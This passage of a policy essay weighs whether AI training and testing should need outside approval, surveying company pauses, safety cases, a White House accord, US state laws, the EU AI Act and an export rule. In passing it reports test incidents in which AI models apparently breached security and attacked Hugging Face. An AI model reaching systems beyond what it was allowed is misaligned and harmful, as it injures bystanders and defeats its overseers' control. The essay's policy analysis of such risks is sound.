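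The objection about safety research is harder to answer, because all three incidents happened in tests meant to find dangers. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of a problem, and a developer learns nothing from tests while they are stopped. If every test had to wait months for a permit, companies might release models that they understood less well. Researchers who study small models, or who only read records of earlier runs, should not need permission. Qualified testers could have standing approval. But a general exemption for safety research would free from review the kind of work that has already harmed people.

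The final objection is that rivals would continue. If one company waits six months for approval, a competitor may train a similar model with fewer precautions, and a national law doesn't bind foreign laboratories. This objection is serious if the purpose is to prevent a catastrophe that any developer could cause. It is much weaker as a defence of the July tests, because better precautions at OpenAI would have spared Hugging Face that attack whatever other companies did. Such precautions also need not take as much time as a long pause, though OpenAI says its improvements took substantial work and delayed its research. Schneier remarks that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the attacker had been a Chinese company's model, which suggests that governments have some reason to agree on rules for tests that may cross borders.

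### Who decides now

At present the companies mostly decide when to stop and restart this work. After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold while it looked for more evidence of safety. OpenAI chose when to pause and also decides what evidence is enough to resume. Anthropic's incidents led to a temporary halt in training as well as testing, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database.

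A company can also change its own rules, so bystanders can't rely on its pledge to pause development. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. This change made the argument about rivals company policy.

In September OpenAI proposed that, before training a system, developers prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. This is close to what the argument for permission calls for, but much depends on who may reject a safety case. The same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside companies, co-ordination on the pace of progress, and international co-operation. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators, and OpenAI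 promised to do the same. The evaluators could observe training as it happens, but a company can let them in without agreeing to wait for their approval.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September also covers work inside the companies. On 3 December they agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor and announce a process for checking that its models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and a board committee should aim to meet by then to review compliance. These controls could apply to training and testing, but the accord is voluntary and the companies choose their auditors.

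Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, described a separate federal framework for voluntary evaluation of advanced models before their public release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system, and notes that the government has not published it and that it is unclear which models it covers. A review at release would not have covered the model behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI had no plans to release it.

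State laws regulate developers as well as their products. According to the lawyer Tam in *United States*, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. The frameworks must also cover catastrophic risks from models that a company uses only internally. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of these laws requires a permit for training. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its law will affect AI policy well beyond the state. Bills in Congress would require audits and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November.

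European law regulates training most directly, because the AI Act's duties begin at pre-training for the models it covers. But the Act doesn't require approval before a training run starts, and its research exemptions may cover a model that stays inside the company.

The United States now requires a licence for some training, but as an export control rather than a safety measure. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a rule of 19 November that restricts remote access to large amounts of computing power, including access used to train models for organisations in China and other listed countries. An American company that trains a model in the United States for its own use doesn't need a licence under the rule, however dangerous the run might be to other people.
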